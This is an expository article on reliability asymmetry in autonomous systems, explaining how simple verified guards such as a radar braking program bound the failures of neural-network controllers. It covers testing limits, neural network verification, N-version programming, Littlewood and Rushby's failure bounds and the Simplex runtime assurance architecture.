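# Reliability asymmetry in autonomous systems: using verifiable components to bound learned ones

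## Why learned components are trusted less than the parts around them

Many autonomous vehicles, aircraft and robots combine a neural network, which performs most of the machine's tasks, with a much simpler program that limits what the network may do. Engineers can verify the simple program thoroughly but not the network, so they base their claim that the machine is safe mainly on the simple program. Reliability asymmetry means deliberately dividing a machine this way.

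For example, a neural network might steer a small grocery delivery vehicle through city streets and set its speed, using camera images and distance measurements from lidar, a laser scanner. A separate program, a few hundred lines long, reads a forward-facing radar, computes the vehicle's stopping distance, and applies the brakes when something solid is closer than that. The program cannot find an address, steer around a parked van or recognise a red light, but its developers have proved that it brakes whenever the radar reading shows an object within the stopping distance.

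A vehicle's *autonomy stack* is the chain of software and hardware that turns sensor data into movement. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) lists its stages in a lidar-based car: processing raw sensor data, perceiving objects and lanes, localising the car, predicting what other road users will do, planning a path, and controlling steering, brakes and acceleration. In the delivery vehicle, one network covers nearly all of these stages. This network is a *learned component*, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and that nobody can currently verify it to the level its role would demand.

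The braking program is a *guard*, the verifiable part that checks a learned component and can reject, correct or replace its output. It contains a monitor, which compares the radar distance with the stopping distance, and a *fallback*, the verified behaviour that takes over when the guard rejects the network's output. In this vehicle, the fallback is braking to a halt. Engineers call this kind of monitoring and intervention during operation runtime assurance. A well-known example is the Simplex architecture, which switches from an unverified controller to a verified one.

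*Authority* is a component's power to determine what the machine physically does. *Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence and argument, that failures will stay below a stated bound. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome recent work that makes AI systems more reliable, but they say it does not amount to assurance until someone can justify a limit on how often the system will fail (*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, 2024, revised June 2025).

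### Failure rate, evidence and authority

A component's failure rate, the strength of the evidence for that rate, and the component's authority are different things, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose the delivery vehicle's network has driven for a year without hitting anything. It may fail less often than the braking program, which sometimes stops the vehicle for a manhole cover. But a year's record is not enough to show that the network will cause less than one serious collision in a million hours, whereas the proof of the braking program supports a strong claim about one narrow behaviour. The designers decide how much authority each component has, and they could connect the network directly to the brakes even with little evidence that it is reliable.

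Designers who use reliability asymmetry tolerate a failure rate in the network that they cannot bound tightly. They give the network broad authority over ordinary driving, which the guard, a braking program, can withdraw at any moment. The guard controls only braking, but the network cannot overrule it, and it receives most of the verification effort. This practice is older than machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as normal in critical systems for engineers to try to separate the parts that remove or mitigate hazards from those that deliver general functionality, so that the portion needing the highest assurance stays small. However, a vehicle that brakes hard for no reason on a fast road may cause a crash behind it, so the evidence for a guard has to cover needless interventions as well as missed ones.

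"Reliability asymmetry" is not an established term. The closest phrase in the literature is "asymmetric fault tolerant architectures", from Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). These architectures have two channels, each able to do the safety task by itself. Engineers claim only that one channel is reliable, while the other is so simple that they can plausibly claim it contains no critical fault. Littlewood and Rushby's examples included nuclear shutdown systems, simple monitors that check complex subsystems on airliners, and heart pacemakers that back up their firmware with a hardware "safety core". They used the difference between the two claims to bound the pair's failure probability by a product of two numbers, one for each channel. Their complex channel was conventionally engineered software, too large for anyone to call fault-free.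 A learned component is a harder case of the same problem because it gives reviewers much less to inspect.

### What testing can and cannot justify

The obvious way to gain confidence in the network is to drive it a great deal and count the failures. A demand is an occasion on which the network must respond correctly, and the network's *probability of failure on demand* (pfd), *p*, is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen one. The chance that it passes *n* independent demands without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest *p* compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence. For small *p* the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A clean record over a thousand demands therefore supports a claim no stronger than about three failures per thousand. Supporting a claim of one failure per million takes about three million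 demands without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs.

The same arithmetic applies to hours of operation. Bloomfield and Rushby use "weak", "modest" and "strong" assurance for failure rates of roughly one in a thousand, a million and a billion, and the evidence needed grows in step:

| Bound on failures per hour | Assurance | Failure-free hours needed at 95% confidence | One vehicle running day and night |
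|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | weak | 3,000 | about 4 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | modest | 3 million | about 340 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | strong | 3 billion | about 340,000 years |

Commercial aircraft have to meet the standard in the last row of the table, because regulators require that catastrophic failures should not occur in the operational life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that even a laxer standard than 95% confidence would require 115,000 years of testing, or 115 years with a thousand copies running at once. Cars may need to be almost as reliable. The United States has a little over ten road deaths per billion miles, so a self-driving car ten times safer would cause about one. Showing that by driving alone would take some three billion miles without a death. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, thought a tenfold improvement would be far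 from enough for the public, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target of 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers plausible.

These figures also assume that the test demands are a random sample of those the vehicle will meet, that the pass or fail judgments are correct, and that future conditions will resemble past ones. Ten thousand trips down the same quiet street provide far fewer than ten thousand independent demands.

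Aircraft software still meets its targets because its makers combine testing with review. Reviewers examine the requirements, design and code until they have good reason to believe that few or no faults remain. This prior confidence makes each failure-free hour of testing stronger evidence. Without it, *n* hours free of failure give only about even odds of another *n*. An assessor who is already 95% confident that the software has no faults can expect about 10*n* more, on the calculation Bloomfield and Rushby cite. A manufacturer can then proceed in stages, with 10,000 hours of tests supporting the 100,000 hours that a small fleet will run in its first year, and that year's record supporting the next. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, accepts this staged method when justified confidence comes first, but objects to basing it on tests and accumulated mileage alone.

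Training a neural network adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network performs well on examples. No engineer can point to the weights that implement a given requirement or explain why they will do so in every case. Developers hope that a network that works on the training examples will work in all similar situations, but they have no strong method for guaranteeing it, so almost all the evidence that the network meets its requirements has to come from tests.

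Retraining puts even the test results in question. A fleet of 1,000 delivery vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, needs 300 days without a failure to reach three million hours. If the company retrains the network every month, no version reaches that total. The earlier hours still have some value, since the new network may behave much like the old one, but someone has to argue that it does and support the argument with something other than the old mileage. Bloomfield and Rushby name software updates among the changes that any inference from past operation must address. The braking program's developers can leave it untouched through many retrainings and keep its proof. Its field record applies less directly after a retraining, because a network that drives differently will bring the vehicle into different situations.

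### How far formal verification reaches

Formal verification avoids the counting problem because a proof covers every input in a stated set at once. Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks at a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Each task has a network, a set of inputs, a property that the outputs should have and a time limit. The tool must prove the property for the entire set or find an input that violates it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182.

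This high success rate was achieved on small problems. One long-standing set of tasks uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The competition's object detector is a version of YOLO, a widely used design, with its main body replaced by a much smaller network and its images cut to 52 pixels square. The vision transformers, a more recent type of image network, have only two or three layers (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The largest network in both years was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and its tasks concern only small changes to pixel values. The organisers write in both reports that neural network verification "remains an open problem".

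Besides size, another difficulty is that most of the image tasks ask about robustness, meaning whether the network's answer stays the same when the pixels change slightly. A proof of robustness shows that the answer is stable for small changes to one particular image. It does not show that the answer is correct, and it does not cover images outside that range. Nobody knows how to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian as numerical conditions on pixels. Bloomfield and Rushby object to robustness research on the ground that a self-driving car needs accurate perception.

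Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but verification still sometimes fails to finish, and the networks become less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen contributed six such image classifiers to the 2026 competition. The verification tool α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image and ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, and on 14.33% of the images for the worst of the six networks. One of the networks was trained to withstand the larger of two pixel changes on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It labelled 57% of the test images correctly, and the tool could prove the label stable for only 35%.

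The verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong or unsupported answer from the competition winner and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, solved 3,108 tasks and is not listed among the tools with wrong answers. The organisers eventually want to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier itself.

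Verification is still useful for learned components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) cites an emergency-braking controller, trained by trial and error, that researchers verified together with a mathematical model of the vehicle's motion. The result holds for the inputs and vehicle model they assumed. For foundation models, the very large networks behind current language and vision systems, Zheng and colleagues advise against trying to prove the whole model correct. They recommend proofs for the parts and interfaces whose correct behaviour can be stated precisely, and monitoring during operation for much of the rest.

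### Two perspectives on assurance

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two approaches to a component whose reliability neither testing nor proof can establish. Under the dependability perspective, designers minimise their trust in learned parts and surround them with simpler systems, at least some of which they can assure by conventional means. Under the trustworthiness perspective, engineers seek assurance for the learned parts themselves, through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination.

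Bloomfield and Rushby argue mainly for dependability. Their central reason is that strong assurance requires understanding how a component works, which they consider infeasible for current learned systems. They call proposals for AI with built-in safety guarantees speculative, and they complain that people working from the trustworthiness perspective often fail to assess realistically the possible harm and how confident we must be that it will be prevented. They also see a precedent in critical systems, whose builders have long had to include bought-in software of uncertain pedigree and handled it in much the same way, by limiting what depended on it.

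The case for trustworthiness starts from the weaknesses of simple guards. A guard can only catch errors that somebody has defined, so it depends on clear safety requirements. It tends to intervene late and abruptly, whereas a system with better perception could notice a hazard sooner and respond more gently. In many machines the guard itself needs learned perception to recognise its surroundings, so its own assurance depends on a learned part. Bloomfield and Rushby accept these points. They regard the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum, say that practical systems need both, and place a design on the spectrum by how much its safety argument relies on the learned parts. They envisage layers of guards, in which a capable guard with some learned perception is backed by a simpler one, and so on down to a guard that engineers can assure conventionally.

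In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues take a similar approach to faults unrelated to learning, such as control software that misses its deadlines. They tolerate the faults and calculate how far these can push the machine from its intended path. This works when engineers have a good mathematical model of the machine and can put limits on the errors, but the errors of a network that interprets street scenes are hard to limit.

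The delivery vehicle lies between the two ends of the spectrum. Its maker can base the claim that it avoids collisions with solid objects ahead mostly on the radar and the braking program, relying little on the network. The braking program cannot detect traffic lights, so any claim that the vehicle stops at red lights has to rest on the network.

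## The reliability argument for unequal channels

The maker of the delivery vehicle has a limited budget for preventing collisions. It could spend everything on one driving program, pay three teams to write separate programs that vote on each decision, or set aside part of the money for a simple braking program. The computer scientist Lui Sha argued for the simple program in *Using simplicity to control complexity* (2001). He questioned the intuition behind voting, which is that three teams seem unlikely to make the same mistake.

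### Sha's effort model

Sha's argument rests on three postulates, which appear in the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on his own. Other things being equal, more complex software is harder to make reliable. Developers fix the obvious faults quickly, but the last few take much more work to find, if anyone ever finds them. And every project has a finite budget. A simple formula fits the postulates about complexity and effort:

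R = exp(−kCt/E)

Here R is the probability that the software runs for a time *t* without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort its developers put in, and *k* is a constant. The failure rate is kC/E, so it doubles when the complexity doubles and halves when the effort doubles. Each further halving takes twice as much additional effort as the one before, in line with the postulate about the last few faults. Because the budget is finite, a company that wants three versions has to split E three ways.

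Suppose kCt/E is 0.1, as it would be for one year's use of a program that fails once in ten years on average, an example in the University of Illinois slides. If three versions each work with probability *r* and fail independently, a perfect majority vote works with probability r³ + 3r²(1 − r).

| Use of the budget | kCt/E | Probability of a year without failure |
|---|---|---|
| One version with all the effort | 0.1 | 0.905 |
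| One of three versions, each with a third of the effort | 0.3 | 0.741 |
| Majority vote of those three versions | | 0.833 |
| A core a tenth as complex, with a third of the effort | 0.03 | 0.970 |

The three voting versions are less reliable than the single version, and the core is more reliable than both. The core is more reliable only because its share of the complexity is smaller than its share of the effort. If it were a third as complex as the full program, it would be no more reliable than the single version.

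However, the core delivers only the safety-critical function. The slides compare it to the mechanical linkage behind power steering, which lets a driver steer when the power fails but does not make steering easy. They also describe a student, Joe, who has to write a sorting routine. He knows a slow method well and has an even chance of getting a fast one right. He earns an A for a fast correct routine, a B for a slow correct one and an F for a wrong one. Joe can run the fast method, check its result, and use the slow method if the check fails. This guarantees him at least a B, with an even chance of an A. It works because a program can easily check whether a list is in order, but checking a driving decision is much harder.

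The exponential form is an assumption that fits the postulates, and nobody derived it from failure data. Its main input, complexity, is also hard to measure. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012), in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, note that software engineers have no accepted measure of how complex a problem or program is, and mostly count lines of code instead. They still think that separating safety from control makes the safety part much easier to verify. At the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada, the safety systems had tens of thousands of lines and the control system hundreds of thousands. Wassyng and colleagues expect the difficulty of analysing a program to grow exponentially with its size. If they are right, Sha's formula, in which the failure rate grows only in proportion to complexity, understates the advantage of a small core.

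The example's result also depends on setting kCt/E to 0.1. The slides conclude that diversity "does not win", but in this model that holds only when failures are fairly likely. If kCt/E is 0.01, the single version fails in about 1% of years, the core alone in 0.30%, and the three voting versions in 0.26%. An unequal pair does far better than any of these. If the complex program gets two-thirds of the effort and the core gets the rest, the probability that both fail in the same year is about 0.0045%. But the figures for the vote and the pair both assume that failures are independent, and for critical software, where failures have to be rare, the results depend mostly on this assumption.

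### Why separately written programs fail together

In N-version programming, separate groups each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and a decision rule such as a majority vote selects the output. The method depends on the claim that independent programming efforts will greatly reduce the chance of identical faults. Algirdas Avizienis, who developed the method at UCLA, called this claim a "fundamental conjecture" (quoted in Tröger, 2010, *Software Dependability*).

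John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a more precise version of this claim, that the programs' failures are statistically independent. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version had to pass 200 typical inputs, and the researchers then ran it on a million more, generated to resemble real use. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that they could reject independence at the 99% confidence level. The versions failed on 0.0007 of the inputs on average, and six never failed. Groups of three failed on 0.00004 of the inputs, compared with about 0.0000015 if failures had been independent. Voting therefore reduced failures about 17-fold, whereas independence would have meant a reduction of more than 400-fold.

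Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the programmers had worked casually, that the testing was inadequate, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They cited a later UCLA study in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. In their own experiment, faults in unrelated parts of two programs often caused failures on the same input. They also pointed to a NASA project with 20 versions, developed by a method similar to UCLA's. The group that analysed those versions, which included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. In both the NASA project and Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three failed much less often than single versions, but the benefit can't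 be calculated by multiplying failure rates.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee's explanation was that some demands are hard for every programmer. Suppose that no version fails on 99% of demands, while on the other 1% each version has a 10% chance of failing. Each version then has a pfd of 0.001. Both versions fail on 1% of the hard demands, so a pair in which either version can prevent harm fails once in 10,000 demands. Multiplying the two pfds would give only one failure in a million. The figures differ because when one version fails, the demand is probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

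In general, the pair's pfd is

pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that programs developed by each team's methods will fail on a given demand, and the covariance measures how far the same demands are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller showed that the covariance can be negative if the teams use sufficiently different methods, so that one finds easy what the other finds hard. But an assessor who knows both pfds still cannot calculate the pair's pfd without the covariance, which is rarely known and hard to estimate.

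Engineers have tried to get around this by using cautious figures. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe a protection system whose engineers needed a pfd of one in a million. They claimed 0.0001 for one channel and 0.01 for the other, believed that both figures were very pessimistic, and multiplied them in the hope that this pessimism would outweigh any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that pessimism about each channel and optimism about their joint behaviour are different things. They ask the assessor instead for a probability *d* that the channels are worse than independent. In that case the pair is, at worst, no better than its better channel, so before any joint testing its pfd is at most

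pfd_A × pfd_B × (1 − d) + pfd_A × d

where A is the better channel. With two channels at 0.001 and 10% doubt, this comes to about 0.0001, only ten times better than one channel alone. Testing the pair together helps, but the amount needed depends heavily on the initial doubt. For channels at 0.0001 and 0.001, an assessor with 10% doubt needs 43,667 demands without a failure to support a claim of one in a million. With 1% doubt, 1,055 are enough.

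### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by making a different kind of claim about one of the channels, namely that it might have no design faults. Their work grew out of the difficulty of assessing the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Either of two channels can shut the reactor down. The Primary Protection System is software of about 100,000 lines, much of it for testing its own hardware and managing redundant parts. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that the system's designers at first had to show a pfd of 0.0001, but the regulator accepted 0.001 after a study found the resulting risk tolerable. The Secondary Protection System is hard-wired, does much less, and does not depend on software, so the claim is made about this channel.

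Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. Perfection is a weaker claim than correctness, because a perfect channel may still violate detailed requirements that don't affect safety. Since a claim of perfection may be wrong, they give the channel a *probability of imperfection*, the chance that it contains a fault that could cause a critical failure. Let p_A be the pfd of the complex channel A and p_B the probability of imperfection of the simple channel B. They first assume that both numbers are known, and the proof then takes four steps.

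1. On any demand, A either works or fails, and B is either perfect or imperfect. If A works, the system is safe. If B is perfect, the system is also safe. The system can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Even then, B might handle the demand correctly. Littlewood and Rushby ignore this possibility and assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The system's pfd is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
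3. That probability equals the probability that B is imperfect, p_B, multiplied by the probability that A fails given that B is imperfect.
4. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, the same on every demand. Once p_A is known, this fact gives no further information about whether A will fail on a randomly chosen demand. The probability that A fails is therefore still p_A, and the system's pfd is at most p_A × p_B.

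Hard demands do not undermine this argument. They make two channels fail together, but whether B is imperfect does not depend on the demand. Step 2 also allows for the worst possible dependence, in which B fails on every demand that A fails on.

In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) use two urns to explain why A's failure is independent of B having a fault. The first urn holds all the demands the system could meet, and the demand drawn determines whether A fails. The second holds all the programs that B's development process could have produced, and the program drawn determines whether B has a fault. Neither draw affects the other.

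For Sizewell B, p_A is 0.001. If assessors put the secondary system's probability of imperfection at 0.01, an illustrative figure, the bound is 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 demands. This bound is an average over two cases. If the installed secondary system has no critical design fault, design faults will never make both channels fail together. If it has one, the pair may be no better than the primary system alone, with one failure in 1,000 demands. A regulator who accepts the bound therefore also accepts a 1% chance that the secondary system has such a fault and may add nothing.

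### What the assessor does not know

In practice, assessors have only beliefs about p_A and p_B, and these beliefs may be linked. If A fails during testing, an assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, which would cast doubt on B as well. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the requirements are sound, with p_A = 0.0005 and p_B = 0.005, or flawed, with p_A = 0.0015 and p_B = 0.015. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the product is 0.0000125, a quarter more than the product of the averages.

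Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only good reason for such a link is concern about faults common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared part. They therefore collect this concern into a separate probability, *s*, that a common fault exists, and assume that if it does the system is certain to fail. The remaining beliefs can then be treated as independent, and the system's pfd is at most

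s + (1 − s) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates for the two channels, assuming no common fault. With *s* at 0.00001, P_A at 0.001 and P_B at 0.01, the result is about 0.00002. Half of it comes from *s*.

No claim for the system can go below *s*. British nuclear assessors have a recommended limit of 0.00001 on claims about common faults, because some doubt about requirements and hazards always remains. With *s* at that limit, reducing P_A and P_B to 0.0001 each would make their product one in 100 million, but the bound would still be just over one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby say this may be a warning against extreme reliability claims, or it may show that their simplification is too crude for systems that need extreme reliability, because *s* combines real common faults with uncertainty about how the beliefs are linked.

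Littlewood and Povyakalo's alternative, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", needs no assumption about how the beliefs are linked. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 0.0001, and 90% confident that p_B is below 0.0001, can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below one in 100 million. This looks much stronger than the bound with *s*, but it leaves up to a 15% chance that the pfd is higher and doesn't indicate how much higher.

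It is also difficult to assign a value to p_B. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for a simple channel that engineers have analysed thoroughly, ideally with machine-checked proofs. They admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. A proof alone does not establish perfection, because the specification behind it may be wrong. If assessors find even one critical failure in the final assessment, the claim of perfection is disproved and the developers have to replace the whole channel.

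Successful tests are surprisingly weak evidence of perfection. A channel that passes every test may be perfect, or it may have a fault so rare that the tests never triggered it. Zhao and colleagues report that, under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an infinite run of successes would not increase confidence in perfection. They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", which means having a pfd below some very small number ε. If p_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the system's pfd is at most

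ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

The product p_A × p_B covers the case where B is not quasi-perfect, by the same reasoning as before. If B is quasi-perfect, the system fails only when B does, which has probability at most ε.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of ε. Zhao and colleagues consider a reactor protection system that faces about two demands a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance of no failures in those 100 demands, ε should be about 0.0001. For one plant, such a channel is practically as good as a perfect one. But if p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01, the bound is about 0.00011, eleven times the figure for possible perfection, and nearly all of it comes from ε. To bring the bound back to about 0.00001, ε has to be about 0.000001. Quasi-perfection makes test results more useful, but assessors still have to rule out very rare faults.

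### Guards that act when they should not

The argument so far covers only failures to act. A channel that can shut down a reactor can also shut it down needlessly, so a second channel adds a second source of needless shutdowns. Real demands on the system are rare, which keeps the risk from missed ones low, but a needless shutdown can happen at any time.

The delivery vehicle differs from Sizewell B in another way. Its network drives all the time, and the guard only watches for unsafe behaviour and steps in. Littlewood and Rushby call this a monitored architecture and work with rates of failure per hour instead of failures per demand. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

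risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B × P₂)

| | Missed hazards | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one event | c₁ | c₂ |
| Hourly rate due to parts that the guard shares with the main channel | M₁ | M₂ |
| Hourly rate of the underlying failure | F_A, for unsafe behaviour by the main channel | F_B, for needless interventions by a guard with a fault of this kind |
| Probability that the guard has a fault of this kind | P₁ | P₂ |

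The derivation for missed hazards follows the four steps above, with the main channel's failure rate in place of its pfd. Needless interventions come from the guard, so a claim about the network cannot reduce them. If the guard is perfect in this respect and shared parts cause no trouble, the guard never intervenes needlessly. Otherwise, it intervenes needlessly at the rate F_B.

Suppose the network would cause a collision once in 10,000 hours and P₁ is 0.001. Ignoring shared parts, the guard reduces collisions to at most one in ten million hours. Suppose P₂ is 0.01 and a guard with this kind of fault would brake needlessly once in 100 hours. The expected rate of needless braking is then one in 10,000 hours. If a collision does a thousand times as much harm as a needless stop, both contribute equally to the risk. On a quiet street, where a needless stop causes a delay of a few seconds, the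 guard is clearly worthwhile. On a fast road, where a sudden stop may cause a crash, the same guard could add more risk than it removes.

The evidence that the guard won't intervene needlessly may therefore have to be stronger than the evidence that it won't miss hazards. Littlewood and Rushby consider 0.001 good enough for P₁, since it already removes most of the danger from missed hazards. When a needless intervention has serious consequences, they suggest that P₂ may have to be as low as one in a million. Testing can relax this requirement. If tests of the guard produce no needless interventions and support an F_B of about 0.001, a P₂ of 0.001 is enough, because the product of the two is about one in a million. Designers can also make the consequences less severe, for instance by having the vehicle slow down gently before it brakes hard.

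A perfect guard can still intervene needlessly. When the delivery vehicle stops for a manhole cover, the braking program follows its specification, because the radar shows a solid object within the stopping distance. The mistake is treating that reading as a sign of danger. A monitor on an American Airlines flight in 1997 also worked as specified but made an emergency worse. Littlewood and Rushby argue that no one can sensibly claim that a sensor reading matches a danger perfectly, since the match is good in some situations and poor in others. Engineers have to estimate how often the match fails, and a low P₂ does not make up for a poor match.

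They also advise against having the guard check the main software against its own requirements. Critical software usually meets those requirements, and when something goes wrong, the requirements themselves are often at fault. A guard is more useful if it checks a property that matters directly to safety, such as how much clear road lies ahead of the vehicle.

### When the complex channel is learned

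The proof does not depend on how A works. It uses the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and a neural network has such a probability just as a conventional program does. Testing can support a claimed failure probability of 0.001 with about 3,000 failure-free demands, so developers of learned components can realistically provide the evidence that the asymmetric design requires.

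In a reactor, demands are usually months apart, and Zhao and colleagues treat everything from the first departure from safe operation to shutdown as one demand. For the delivery vehicle, a comparable demand would be an entire encounter with a pedestrian or a parked van. Successive camera images are almost the same, so counting each one as a separate demand would make the test record look thousands of times larger than it is.

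The argument's weak point is that p_A depends on the mix of situations the vehicle meets. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini stress that engineers cannot measure a program's reliability in one environment and apply the figure to another. Suppose the network fails on 0.0005 of demands in dry daylight and on 0.02 of demands in snow at night. If snowy nights make up 1% of demands, p_A is about 0.0007, and with p_B at 0.01 the bound for the pair is 0.000007. If the company expands to a northern city where snowy nights make up 20% of demands, p_A rises to 0.0044 and the bound to 0.000044, more than six times as high, with no change to the code. Conventional software has the same problem, but engineers have little besides tests to show them which conditions matter for a network.

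A change in how often each kind of demand occurs does not affect p_B, because a guard with no critical faults handles every demand correctly. Retraining the network does not affect p_B either, although engineers have to estimate p_A again. The reliability bound still holds if the network trains with the guard switched on and learns to rely on it, or if the network's remaining errors cluster where the guard also fails. The proof already assumes the worst case, in which a faulty guard fails on every demand that the network fails on, provided that engineers measure p_A on the finished network and count the cases in which the guard had to intervene as network failures.

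A program can meet its specification and still fail on new kinds of demand. If the braking program's developers calculated the stopping distance for a dry, level road, the program will brake too late on an icy hill. Claims about p_B therefore hold only within the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to operate, and only if the guard's requirements are right for all of those conditions.

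The safety claim still depends heavily on the network. With p_A at 0.001 and p_B at 0.01, the network lowers the bound by a factor of 1,000 and the guard by a factor of 100. Without evidence about the network, engineers would have to assume that p_A could be as high as 1, and the bound would be p_B, or one failure in 100 demands. To claim one in 100,000 from the guard alone, they would need a p_B of 0.00001, ten times lower than the lowest value Littlewood and Rushby consider credible. A guard lets engineers rely on a more modest claim about the network, but they still need evidence for that claim.

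Learning can also create new common faults. Suppose the vehicle's developers never think of loads that hang from cranes, so the people who label the training images do not mark them as obstacles, and the engineers who write the guard's requirements aim the radar at objects near the ground. The network and the braking program share no code and work on different principles, but both will let the vehicle drive into a hanging steel beam. This risk belongs in *s*, and neither more training nor a better proof of the braking program would reduce it.

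## Switching from a learned controller to a verified fallback

The reliability bounds for unequal channels assume that a fault-free guard prevents harm whenever the learned component fails. On a moving machine, the guard can do this only if it acts early enough. Once the delivery vehicle is a metre from a parked van at full speed, even perfect braking can't prevent a collision. The Simplex architecture is the best-known way to decide when the guard should take over. It is more than two decades old, and Zheng and colleagues built on it in 2026.

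### One control cycle

A machine under Simplex has a learned controller, a fallback, and a decision module that chooses which of them is in control. The simplest rule, which lets the learned controller continue as long as the machine's next state (a set of numbers such as position and speed) is safe, fails for anything with momentum. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash, because the car would need about 167 metres to stop if it braked at 6 m/s².

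The decision module therefore checks whether the next state lies in the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. At speed *v* and deceleration *b*, the rover needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop, so its state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is farther away than that.

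The recoverable region depends on the fallback as well as on the machine. At 15 m/s and 6 m/s² of braking, the delivery vehicle needs 18.75 m to stop. A fallback that only brakes will hit a parked van 17 m ahead, but one that can also steer might get past. Hobbs and colleagues use the term viability kernel for the largest set of states that some controller could keep safe. A particular fallback's recoverable region always lies inside the kernel and may be much smaller.

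Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The sensors report the current state.
2. The learned controller proposes a command.
3. The decision module predicts every state in which the machine could end the cycle if it carried out the command.
4. If all of those states are recoverable, the machine carries out the command. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback's command.

Phan and colleagues list three ways to do the third step. The decision module can switch, whatever the command, whenever the machine is close enough to the region's boundary to cross it within one cycle. It can also simulate the command for one cycle if the machine's response is fully predictable, or compute the set of all states the machine might reach if the response is uncertain. The last two methods take longer than measuring the distance to the boundary, but they cause fewer interventions because a harmless command near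 the boundary can still run.

### Why the machine stays safe

Let β(s) be the fallback's command in state *s*, and f(s, a) the state that follows when the machine carries out command *a* in state *s*. Phan and colleagues define the recoverable region R as the largest set of states with two properties. R contains no unsafe state, and if *s* is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R as well. The safety proof is an induction over control cycles:

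1. The machine starts in R.
2. Suppose it is in R at the beginning of some cycle. If the decision module accepts the learned controller's command, the next state is in R, because the module has checked this.
3. If the module rejects the command, the fallback acts, and the next state is in R because the fallback never leads out of R.
4. In both cases the next cycle also begins in R. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle, so the machine never leaves R and never reaches an unsafe state.

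The proof assumes nothing about the learned controller, so it holds even if the controller issues random commands. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the guard therefore does not become harder as the learned controller grows more complex. Engineers still need some evidence about the learned controller, because the guard may contain a fault despite the proof.

Engineers have to verify four things before the proof applies to a real machine:

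- **The plant model.** These are the equations that predict how the machine responds to commands. If the real machine deviates significantly from them, the guarantee is void. Engineers usually allow for this by adding disturbances of limited size to the equations, so that each prediction is a set of states.
- **The fallback.** It has to keep the machine in R from every state in R, whatever the disturbances.
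- **The switching rule.** It has to reject every command that could lead out of R. Rejecting harmless commands as well is safe but costs capability.
- **The timing.** Each check has to finish before the command takes effect, and the fallback has to be ready to act at once.

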